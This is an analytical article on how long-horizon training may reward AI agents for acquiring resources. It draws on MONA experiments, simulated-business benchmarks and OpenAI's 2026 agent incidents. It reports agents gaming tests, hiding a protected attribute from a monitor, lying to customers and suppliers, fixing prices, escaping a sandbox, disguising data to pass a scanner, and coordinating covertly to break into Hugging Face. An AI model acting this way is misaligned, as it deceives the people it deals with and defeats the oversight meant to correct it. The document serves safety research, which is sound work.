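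Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. The model's measured score was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. Models tried easy tests under both methods. With MONA, easy tests received no more reward than demanding ones, so R₁ − R₀ in the formula for reinforcement pressure was zero and training did not reinforce them over demanding ones. The result held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected how it explored.

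In the other task, the model first summarises a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any hint of it. The model then accepts or rejects the loan using only its own summary. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. Hiding a clue to nationality in the summary therefore helps the model make the correct decision in the second step.

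With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. The change did not affect the MONA model, whose accuracy was about the highest possible without using nationality.

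Ordinary training produced the hidden clue in stages. The first version was a slant that another model could act on without having learned any code. A later, better version depended on the two steps working together. This is consistent with the idea that more elaborate early moves take longer to learn.

In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality openly and hid it in the tone. The researchers think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

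MONA failed when the approval depended on what happened next. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to slant its summaries to influence the fixed model. Its formal horizon was still one step, but the approval made its reward depend on the later result again.

### Horizons between one step and a whole episode

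The researchers used the gridworld to try a range of horizons. An agent has to push a block into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the block going in. The agent can use a second block to cover the camera, then push both blocks into the hole. It gains 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 points for each step. Without discounting, covering the camera increases the total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, but only an agent whose horizon is long enough to include the second block benefits.

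For the intermediate horizons, the agent added up the real rewards over a fixed number of steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end. Rewards beyond the cutoff had no influence, whereas a discount factor would have reduced their influence gradually.

When the overseer's judgement was exact, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one block as intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to cover the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the overseer's judgement. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but if the horizon was too long, it covered the camera. Even with large errors, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizons without covering the camera. A developer whose overseer is unreliable may therefore have to use a longer horizon, closer to the length at which the agent gains by covering the camera.

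This direct comparison of several horizons on the same task is strong evidence about payoff, and its result fits the idea of a break-even horizon. It is very weak evidence about reinforcement pressure, because the researchers found the agents' policies by value iteration, which calculates the best actions from a complete description of the environment. The agents never had to discover the trick by trial and error.

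More foresight doesn't always produce a higher reward. In a three-step example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short horizon also can't rule out every long scheme, because an agent can start one by chance. If the first move of a scheme earns an immediate reward, the agent may make that move without looking further ahead and then be in a position to finish the scheme.

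#### Auctions in which cooperation didn't last

Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive experiment in which an early sacrifice was profitable over a long horizon, but training did not establish that behavior. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a price limit for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and what it paid. Each agent was certain to have the higher limit in half of the auctions. Over the whole series, both would gain if each let the other win for a penny whenever the other had the higher limit. An agent that learned from one auction at a time would have no reason to let the other win.

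The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to produce this cooperation. During training, some agents told each other their limits, some hinted that they would not bid hard in a round, and some used the size of an opening bid as a code. Their rewards rose when they cooperated, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did with MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, in which two agents learned at once and episodes were much longer than in the other language tasks. In the terms of the worked example, cooperation had the higher payoff, but the training signal was too unreliable for the agents to keep cooperating.

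### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can use only the foresight that its overseer recognises. Farquhar and colleagues write that the method will achieve less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition". Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo, the 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so it would have been very hard to teach with MONA.

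How much is lost depends on how well the overseer judges actions. The paper proves that if the approval matches the true long-term value of each action under the best policy, MONA finds that policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, MONA performs at least as well as the expert, assuming training works perfectly. It can therefore exceed human performance, but it cannot discover a plan whose early steps look bad to everyone who judges them.

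One critic rejects MONA mainly because it gives up too much capability. The objection is strongest for strategies that nobody understands in advance, which may include the most valuable things a very capable AI could do. It is weaker for ordinary resources, because an overseer can easily see that a shop has to order stock before Christmas, or that a faster server would help with a week of calculations. Under MONA, the overseer could reward both without rewarding the use of a stolen password.

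The same critic also worries, though less, that a method designed to produce short-term goals might produce long-term ones as well, since an agent may plan beyond anything its training rewarded. A supporter of MONA answered that this might happen but is not certain. He added that ordinary training also covers only a limited period, which is currently short, so even without MONA he doesn't expect schemes to be worthwhile if their benefits would come after that period.

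Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient. They also advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a whole day's work counts as one step, an agent can break into a supplier's account in the morning and profit from it in the afternoon, all within the rewarded horizon.

### Measuring unauthorised acquisition directly

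Neither project measured whether a modern language agent acquires resources without permission. OpenAI Five did not use a language model, and gold was an ordinary part of its game. The models in DeepMind's two-step tasks gained easier tests and hidden information, but not money, machines or access they could keep using.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger proposed studying long-horizon training with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known problem so they can test ways of detecting and fixing it. He called this the next big thing he wanted to focus on, and in November 2025 he thought such experiments had probably just become possible.

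In one such experiment, researchers could train two groups of copies of the same model in the simulated shop. They would credit each action with the number of customers served that day in one group, and that year in the other. Scoring customers instead of money would avoid the problem with OpenAI Five, which earned points for gold itself. The shop would offer both an approved loan and a supplier's account with a poorly protected password, and the researchers would count how often each group used each one. They would also have to check how often the model tried the password before training, because if it never did, both groups would look equally honest.

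## Simulated businesses: rewards at the end of a year

Several research groups have built simulated businesses much like this shop, though they use them to test models, not to train them. The best known is Vending-Bench, developed by Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents behave when they run businesses. In it, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees, and its score is the money it holds when the year ends. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's guide to the current version, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. A model's published score is its average over five runs.

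The model starts with $500. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That score came from a competitive version, where several models run rival machines, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

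Buying stock is an investment that pays back quickly. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's description of a competitive test in which the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and discussed selling them for at least $2.15. One model promised that everyone would sell out in a couple of days. At those prices, each dollar spent on stock returns $1.43. If an agent could put all its money into new stock every two days and always sell out, $500 would grow past $63,000 in 28 days. No model has come close to that in a whole year, so starting capital can't be the main limit. The number of customers, the space in the machine and the agent's own skill presumably matter more.

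The growth of the balance fits this explanation. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a paper about a different business simulation, notes that Claude Fable 5's average balance in Vending-Bench rose steadily after an unsettled start and ended near $5,700. Once an agent has found good suppliers and can keep its machine full, extra money is of little use. The break-even horizon for a batch of drinks is a few days, and the agent spends most of the year repeating the same profitable trade.

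### Bargaining, lying and fixing prices

Reinvesting takings in drinks is part of the agent's job in Vending-Bench. But the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year, and Andon Labs has reported several models going further than reinvestment. According to the newsletter article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the company found that Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer it had processed a refund, tried to coordinate prices with competitors, and deceived suppliers about how much it had bought before.

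According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), its successor Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and the testers found no cases of the deception or power-seeking they had seen in earlier models. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another successor, returned to the old tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

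Opus 5 tried something similar. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the model began selling wholesale without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It also made up better offers from competing suppliers and ignored complaints that deserved refunds, though it did not repeat Opus 4.6's false promise of a refund.

These tactics take different amounts of time to become profitable. Ignoring a refund saves money the same day, and a false quote lowers the price of the next order, so both could increase profits in an episode lasting a week. Controlling a competitor's supplies is worthwhile only if the agent then has weeks or months to dictate prices. Of everything in these accounts, the wholesale schemes therefore fit the claim about long horizons best, while the lies fit it less well. Opus 4.6 also broke rules in a short coding test,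 where it lacked the credentials to submit a change and used another person's access token without permission.

A long horizon can even make honesty more profitable. In the competitive test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the price floor of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Suppose three machines charge $2.15 and share the street's customers equally, so that each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A machine that undercuts the others by a cent might take every sale for one day, earning 64 cents a bottle, before a price war leaves all three with no profit. Keeping the agreement for three days would earn slightly more than that. Cheating therefore earns more in an episode of one or two days, but over a year it earns more only if the rivals fail to retaliate.

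The rivals in the test seem not to have retaliated enough. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted eleven agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Yet Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance. That doesn't show that breaking agreements caused its success. Fable 5 also used deceptive tactics in Vending-Bench but averaged about $5,700, well below Opus 4.6's $8,000.

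Chen and colleagues note that Vending-Bench may reward lying more than a real market would, because a language model plays the suppliers and can accept unrealistic promises. A real wholesaler could check a customer's purchase history before giving a discount.

The models may also have realised that they were in a simulation. Claude World, a site for users of Anthropic's models, concludes this about Opus 4.6 and says it probably influenced the model's behaviour. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs published very different results a few days later. TechFeed attributes the difference to testing methods. It also cites Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

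Every Claude model in these tests had a year to run its business, so a difference between the models, not the length of the task, must explain why Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger worries that training on such a task would select for self-preservation and gathering influence as well as resource acquisition. The rules make this plausible because a bankrupt company earns nothing for the rest of the year. Staying in business is therefore worth all the profit still to come, which is greater when more days remain.

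But Vending-Bench is a test, as Hubinger points out, and we cannot tell from the scores whether any developer trains on similar businesses. The instructions tell the model to plan over a year, whatever period its rewards covered in training. The results therefore show how models act when someone asks them to maximise money over a year, but not that training over a year taught them to act that way.

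### CEO-Bench: spending that takes longer to repay

CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues developed at Princeton University, puts more time between spending and return. An agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software company, for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the simulation ends. The agent manages the company by writing Python programs that call 34 tools and search a database of 19 tables. It can take any number of actions in each simulated week before moving on to the next.

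Almost everything that helps the company costs money before it earns any. Advertising brings in customers, who pay by monthly subscription. Computing capacity keeps the service from slowing down as the number of users grows. Research projects improve the product, but only after a delay of uncertain length. The agent can also buy market research, which reveals more of the 26 customer groups and what they want.

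The simulator's formula for product development shows why starting early helps. Spending x dollars a day on improvements for one group of customers adds quality each day in proportion to

ln(1 + x/5,000).

Doubling a daily budget of $6,000 increases the rate of improvement by only 55%. To reach the same quality in half the time, the agent would have to spend $19,200 a day, which comes to 60% more in total. An agent that starts early pays less for the same improvements and has longer to sell the better product.

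Rival companies gradually reduce the advantage, as wear did for the machines in the worked example. Their launches raise customers' expectations, and they copy broad improvements faster than those aimed at one group of customers. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, a model from xAI.

Chen and colleagues ran each of sixteen models three times. Only three models finished with more than $1 million even in their best run. Fable 5 ended with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million and Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max came fourth with $365,000, and no other model finished with more than about $75,000. An agent that won no customers but spent less than $630,000 over the 500 days would have beaten thirteen of the sixteen models.

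Fable 5 also prepared for the end of its best run. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast its cash, with an operations budget that fell from $35,000 for the next week to $7,000 for the last. Sol let its customer base shrink gradually to nothing by day 420. Both behaviors resemble the rule of investing first and producing later, although a shrinking customer base can also be a sign of failure.

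### Would the winners have led on day 30 or day 100?

If acquiring resources is profitable only over a long horizon, the runs that are ahead on day 500 should have low balances early on. The paper reports some balances that let us check this.

| Run | Balance at an earlier point | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, best run | About $626,000 on day 30 | $12.63 million |
| Fable 5, best run | $12.59 million on day 469 | $12.63 million |
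| GPT-5.6 Sol, best run | At least $11.31 million by day 420 | $11.31 million |
| Rule-based program | At most $880,000 just before day 20 | $15.76 million |

If the episode had ended on day 30, Fable 5 would have had a loss of 37% instead of a twelvefold gain. Any agent that had spent less than $374,000 by then would have beaten it, even with no customers.

The figure for Sol is a deduction. A company without customers has no revenue, so its cash could not have risen after day 420.

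The rule-based program, which Chen and colleagues wrote for comparison, gives a clearer example. It doesn't use a language model, and it finished ahead of every model tested. Each day it spends $6,000 on improvements for one group of customers, $200 on general development and at least $100 on operations, but it doesn't advertise until day 20. Customers in the simulator come from advertising or through existing subscribers, so the program has no customers or revenue for the first 19 days. In that time it spends about $120,000, plus the cost of capacity. If the episode ended then, the best strategy in the paper would leave the business with less money than spending nothing.

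The paper states only one run's balance for day 30 and none for day 100, so the stated balances aren't enough to rank the runs on either day. They show that the eventual winner was losing money on day 30, but not which run was ahead of it. Anyone could compile both rankings, because the paper plots the cash in every run and Chen and colleagues have released the agents' complete records.

Other measures also suggest that an early score would have rewarded different behaviour. Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Fable 5 at first, then lost all its customers midway through the simulation. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended at $33,000. If the episode had ended at that peak, GPT-5.5 would have scored more than twice what Opus 4.8 scored on day 500. A short episode can therefore reward an agent whose business is about to collapse, as well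 as penalise an agent whose business is still paying for its growth.

An agent that knows its task is short can spend less than one whose 500-day run is cut off early. Chen and colleagues told models to maximise their cash over 50 days, and none finished with more than it had started with. The researchers conclude that today's models are weak even at short-term business goals. But it may also be that hardly any strategy can recover its costs in 50 days, in which case the best plan is to spend as little as possible. Searching for the best fixed strategy over 50 days would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, training these models on the 50-day version would at first have rewarded them for investing less.

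### How EcoGym's three businesses reward early investment

The value of an early investment also depends on what the score measures. OPPO's AI agent team varied this measure in *EcoGym* (2026), which simulates three businesses. Each ran for 365 days in their tests.

| Business | Score | What early investment can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Vending | Final net worth | Profit to spend on further stock |
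| Freelance | Total earned from work | Better skills, and less risk of burnout |
| Operation | Average number of daily users | Users who count on every day they stay |

In Vending, net worth includes unsold stock and prepaid orders as well as cash, so an agent can buy stock on the last day without lowering its score. In Vending-Bench, where the score is the money balance, the same purchase would lower it. Counting assets in the final score removes the usual reason to stop acquiring them before the deadline.

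The freelancer in EcoGym improves its skills while it earns, by completing jobs successfully. Failed jobs raise its stress, and it can pay for activities that reduce stress. The score adds up what the agent earns without subtracting what it spends on these activities, so they can lower the score only indirectly, by using time and cash that the agent might need.

Operation puts the agent in charge of an online platform whose users leave unless it acts. It can take one action a day, such as advertising for new users or paying people to create content. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign brings in 100 users and 5% of those remaining leave each day. Over a long period, these users contribute about 2,000 user-days, which raises the average daily number of users over the year-long episode by about 5.5. Running the campaign in January or June makes almost no difference, because most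 of these users leave within a couple of months. With only 16 days left, the same campaign would raise the average by about 3.1.

If the score were the number of users on the last day, a campaign in January would be worthless and the agent should wait until the end to run one. A developer could therefore encourage early or late investment in the same business, over the same number of days, by changing what the score measures.

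EcoGym's results also show little sign of a general ability to run businesses. Of eleven models, Gemini 3 Pro did best in Vending, with an average net worth of $11,275. GPT-5 Mini did worst there but earned the most as a freelancer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in Operation after earning only $61 as a freelancer. Three models earned nothing from freelance work. The Vending scores are averages of five runs, but the others come from a single run each, so some of these changes in rank may be due to luck.

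### A simulated year in a few hours

With a real vending machine, it would take a year to find out whether an investment in January had paid off by December, but a simulation can cover that year as fast as the model acts. A slide in Petersson's talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists about 2,000 turns for a run of Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for each of the other tests. If each turn took 15 seconds, the simulated year would take a little over eight hours.

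This changes the earlier calculation of how many attempts fit into training. In 1,000 hours, a developer could run about 120 simulated years one after another, while an agent with a real machine would still be in the sixth week of its first episode. Simulation can therefore combine the large payoff of a long horizon with the many attempts that training needs to reinforce a rare behaviour. Simulation need not be expensive, either. Fable 5's best 500-day run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model usage fees.

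A limit on running time, such as a rule that no episode may last more than a day, would therefore not stop training from rewarding plans that pay off over a year. Someone who knew how many hours a developer's episodes last would still not know how far ahead those episodes reward an agent for planning.

The training algorithm can still shorten the horizon. A run of 2,000 turns has about five and a half turns for each simulated day. If training discounted rewards by 1% per turn (γ = 0.99), its effective horizon of 100 turns would cover about 18 simulated days. A sale made a month after an investment would be discounted to 19% of its value. Extending the effective horizon to the full year would require a γ of about 0.9995, and credit assignment over 2,000 turns would still be difficult.

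Rewards that depend on the outside world are harder to compress in time. A simulator can cover a year of sales only because its designers have written rules for how customers behave. An agent can learn from it that early investment is profitable under those rules, but the habit of investing early may not carry over to a real company. Chen and colleagues left out fundraising, security and legal compliance, all of which affect what real companies can acquire and how.

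### Payoffs that agents cannot yet reach

Investing well in these simulations could, in theory, earn an agent a great deal of money. Chen and colleagues estimate that NovaMind could earn at most about $2.2 billion, roughly 170 times Fable 5's best result, though they describe this as a loose estimate and not a strategy that anyone has carried out. In practice, agents often lose money by investing. Of the 48 runs in CEO-Bench, 25 ended in bankruptcy. In an earlier experiment described by Futurism, an AI agent with $1,000 to manage bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined itself financially.

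Many failures came from poor information and forecasting. The simulator hides how well each advertising channel works for each group of customers, so agents have to work this out from their records. Choosing at random would put 20% of spending into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in less. Those three were also much worse at predicting their own cash four weeks ahead. An agent gains little from having 500 days to invest if it can't tell which investments are working.

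The software around the model caused some of the difficulty. At the start of each simulated week, the standard set-up erased the agent's record of its actions and kept only its instructions and a memory file it could edit, so time spent on good notes was also an investment. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, the models took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. EcoGym showed its models only their latest 128 steps, so an agent that took all four of its daily actions in Vending could no longer see its record of an investment after about a month.

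The success of the rule-based program suggests that these obstacles are not permanent. Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying only 24 combinations over the full 500 days. The program had unfair advantages, because it could look up the best advertising channel in the simulator's own table, and the search used the same random seed as the final test. But a reinforcement learning algorithm would also get many attempts at the full task, and even this simple search found a strategy that multiplied the money by almost sixteen.

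Training reinforces the choices that earn the agent more at its present level of skill, even if an expert would earn more from different ones. In the formula for reinforcement pressure, R₁ is the average score of attempts that invest. If the agent usually wastes the money, R₁ is lower than R₀, and training will at first teach it to keep its cash. Opus 4.7 already tended to keep its cash without any training on the task. In its best run, it repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and ended with $71,000.

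Investing can still raise an agent's average final cash even if the agent often fails. Two of Sol's three runs went bankrupt around day 190, but the other ended with $11.31 million, so the average was about $3.8 million. An agent that never invested could not have finished with more than $1 million. If the three runs had been training attempts scored on final cash, the update would have strongly reinforced the successful one. Three runs are too few to estimate Sol's true average, but they show how an outcome reward could teach an agent to invest aggressively even if doing so bankrupted the company two times out of three.

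## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026

An agent on real computers can find things that nobody meant it to have, while an agent in a simulated business can acquire only what the designers wrote into the simulation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

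During limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that OpenAI had not expected from its tests. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and reviews the whole of it, not just single actions. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

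### An hour spent on one restriction

One of the failures happened during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each training update is. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one searched for a weakness, found one after an hour and posted the result.

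The access was useful immediately, and OpenAI reports no further use of it. The model could not have got out in a ten-minute episode, but the earlier models gave up before they ran out of time. The difference between them is therefore at least partly in how they used their time.

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private solutions from the system running the evaluation. When an automatic scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner.

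After adding the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only acts that the company judged low in severity. In one of the missed cases, a computing resource had disappeared, and the model began to explore the same user's other machines. It also tried to enter other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI writes that the model had no good reason to do this, though it may have been looking for a replacement. If it was not, this is the closest thing in the July account to acquiring access without a purpose.

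### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

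Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of its agents. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for many days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages through a shared service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

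Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It may or may not be the model described in the July account.

The agents used the message board to ask questions, report results and share tools. Some set up personal mailboxes, and some assigned work to others. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer became a leading coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment traceable to the newcomer.

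Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness did not give access to the flag. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this grader, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

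The investigators looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. They found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or the records of other attempts, and 66 sought shared infrastructure or login credentials. An agent could have several motives. The counts are rough because AI agents did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.

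OpenAI had never set up the grader that the agents were worried about. Any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag, so several days of work by hundreds of agents did nothing to improve their actual scores. The agents were acting on the payoff they expected, whereas training responds to the payoff an agent actually gets. Because this was a test, the agents received no reward.

### What the agents gained, and how soon it could pay

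| Act | Gain | Use for the agent's own task | Earliest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox to publish a contest result | Access | Completed a step in the contest's rules, against the user's instructions | At once |
| Seeking other systems' private solutions | Information, if it succeeded | Would have supplied an answer | At once |
| Exploring other machines after losing a resource | Access to computing power | No good reason, according to OpenAI | Unclear |
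| Asking for help on the message board | Information and help from other agents | Direct, for an agent that was stuck | Within hours |
| Taking over a sandbox that belonged to a third party | Internet access and computing power | Indirect | At once for research, two days later for the attack |
| Collecting Hugging Face credentials | Access | Indirect | Within a day |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Information and more access | Hoped-for clues about the scoring | Hours or days, though it did not pay |
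| Risking its own run in an experiment | Information for other agents | Usually none | Never, for that agent |
| Passing notes to a successor | Help for another agent | Little | Mostly after its own run |
| Reusing access that earlier agents had left behind | Administrator access | Unclear | At once |

In the July account, the model acted to get past whatever was blocking it at that moment, except perhaps when it explored. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents also did work that would help them later. They took over the third-party sandbox on 9 July because it gave them easier access to the internet, and two days later it became a base for the attack. They also built tools for sharing files and for detecting when their machines were about to restart or had just restarted. None of this directly solved any agent's task, and an agent with an hour left would have had little reason to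 do it.

Some agents took their remaining time into account, much as the break-even rule suggests they should. One agent did exploratory work for others and gave its large budget as a reason. Another planned to interfere with the scoring process but dropped the plan minutes before submitting. It estimated that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%.

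The agents still invested in credentials and machines because these might help someone pass ExploitGym. Most of the motives that Wijk and colleagues recorded were about passing the test, although 44 of the 100 agents were also exploring opportunistically. None of the recorded motives was to keep anything for use after the test.

#### Help that came too late for the helper

Several actions in the table could not have raised the score of the agent that took them. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. Rewarding each agent for the outcome of its own task would discourage this, unless the agent had almost nothing to lose.

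Many of the volunteers believed this. They had already seen their flag and expected the grader to disqualify them. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own attempt might already be worth almost nothing. Agents that recruited volunteers also looked for those with little budget left, who would lose less by failing. An agent near the end of its run can therefore be more willing to take risks for others, because it has less reason to protect that run.

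The agents sacrificed little by helping each other, which explains why they were willing to help but not why they wanted to. OpenAI thinks the cooperation on improvised channels began as a generalisation from training with an official collaboration tool, where helping other agents is beneficial. If so, the agents carried the habit into a setting where helping was often not beneficial.

On 19 July, agents from a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the shared software service. Training that scores each episode separately would give the earlier agents no credit for the later agents' access, as with the server that survived the reset in the worked example. It would therefore strengthen the habit of searching for such material more than the habit of leaving it.

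### More time, more chances

A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. If an agent had a 5% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox in each hour of work, it would find one in 34% of eight-hour runs and 91% of 48-hour runs.

OpenAI has some evidence for an effect like this. It gave its agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do in ExploitGym, and agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. The comparison was between runs of the same model, so differences in training or ability cannot explain the result.

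However, a higher limit gives the agent more chances to acquire resources and also more time for an acquisition to pay off. The agents mentioned their remaining budgets in their messages, so they could have planned around them. Comparing the first hour of each run would help separate the two effects. If only the number of chances matters, agents with small and large budgets should be equally likely to start probing in that hour. If agents plan further ahead when they have more time, those with large budgets should start sooner.

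Time alone was also not enough. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Like o1 in the broken security exercise from OpenAI's 2024 tests, these agents had nothing to gain from honest work, but they had days to look for another approach.

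### Greater ability, or more persistence?

A more capable model succeeds in more of its attempts. In the NanoGPT case, the new model tried for longer and succeeded, so its success could be due to ability, persistence or both. Ability may also increase persistence, since an agent that can see itself making progress has a reason to continue.

Size alone does not explain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the research model did most of the damage. It accounted for 95% of the agents involved, though this could be partly because it ran more often. The two models also differed in training, which can make one model better at finding weaknesses than another of the same size.

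After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the software and standing instructions from its commercial products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The instructions don't make a model less able to find a weakness, so ability alone doesn't determine what an agent does. But the commercial software may also have changed what the model could access, and OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary.

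### Instructions that fade

In July, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When OpenAI trained the model specifically to remember them, the model stayed within bounds for longer. This is fairly good evidence that forgetting caused some of the unwanted behaviour, though OpenAI gave no figures and made other changes at about the same time.

The model may have published its contest result on GitHub because it had two conflicting instructions and lost track of the one that mattered. Forgetting can't explain the disguised message, though, because the model wrote that it was evading the scanner.

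Forgetting the original instructions explains even less about the Hugging Face incident. The investigators found that agents often recognised they were out of bounds but rarely changed their behaviour as a result. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Messages from other agents may have worked as new instructions that competed with the original ones.

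### What training reinforced

OpenAI's technical report has the most direct evidence on training. The company reviewed its agents' written reasoning from the training runs that led to the research model. In one of these runs, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment increasingly often as training went on, and some received a positive reward for it.

In one example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator access and used it to change the time. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Both agents got full use of their access within the same task and earned a reward.

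The message board also began in training. In May, an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and started writing their own. OpenAI says the research agents that created the July message board had trained during this period. In the run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

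Unlike the mining in the ROME incident, which had no evident connection to the reward, the unauthorised access here solved the task and the grader rewarded it. The formula for reinforcement pressure predicts that such behaviour will become more common, and it did. Some of the increase could still come from rising ability, because a model that gets better at finding weaknesses will find more of them even if training has not made it more likely to look for them.

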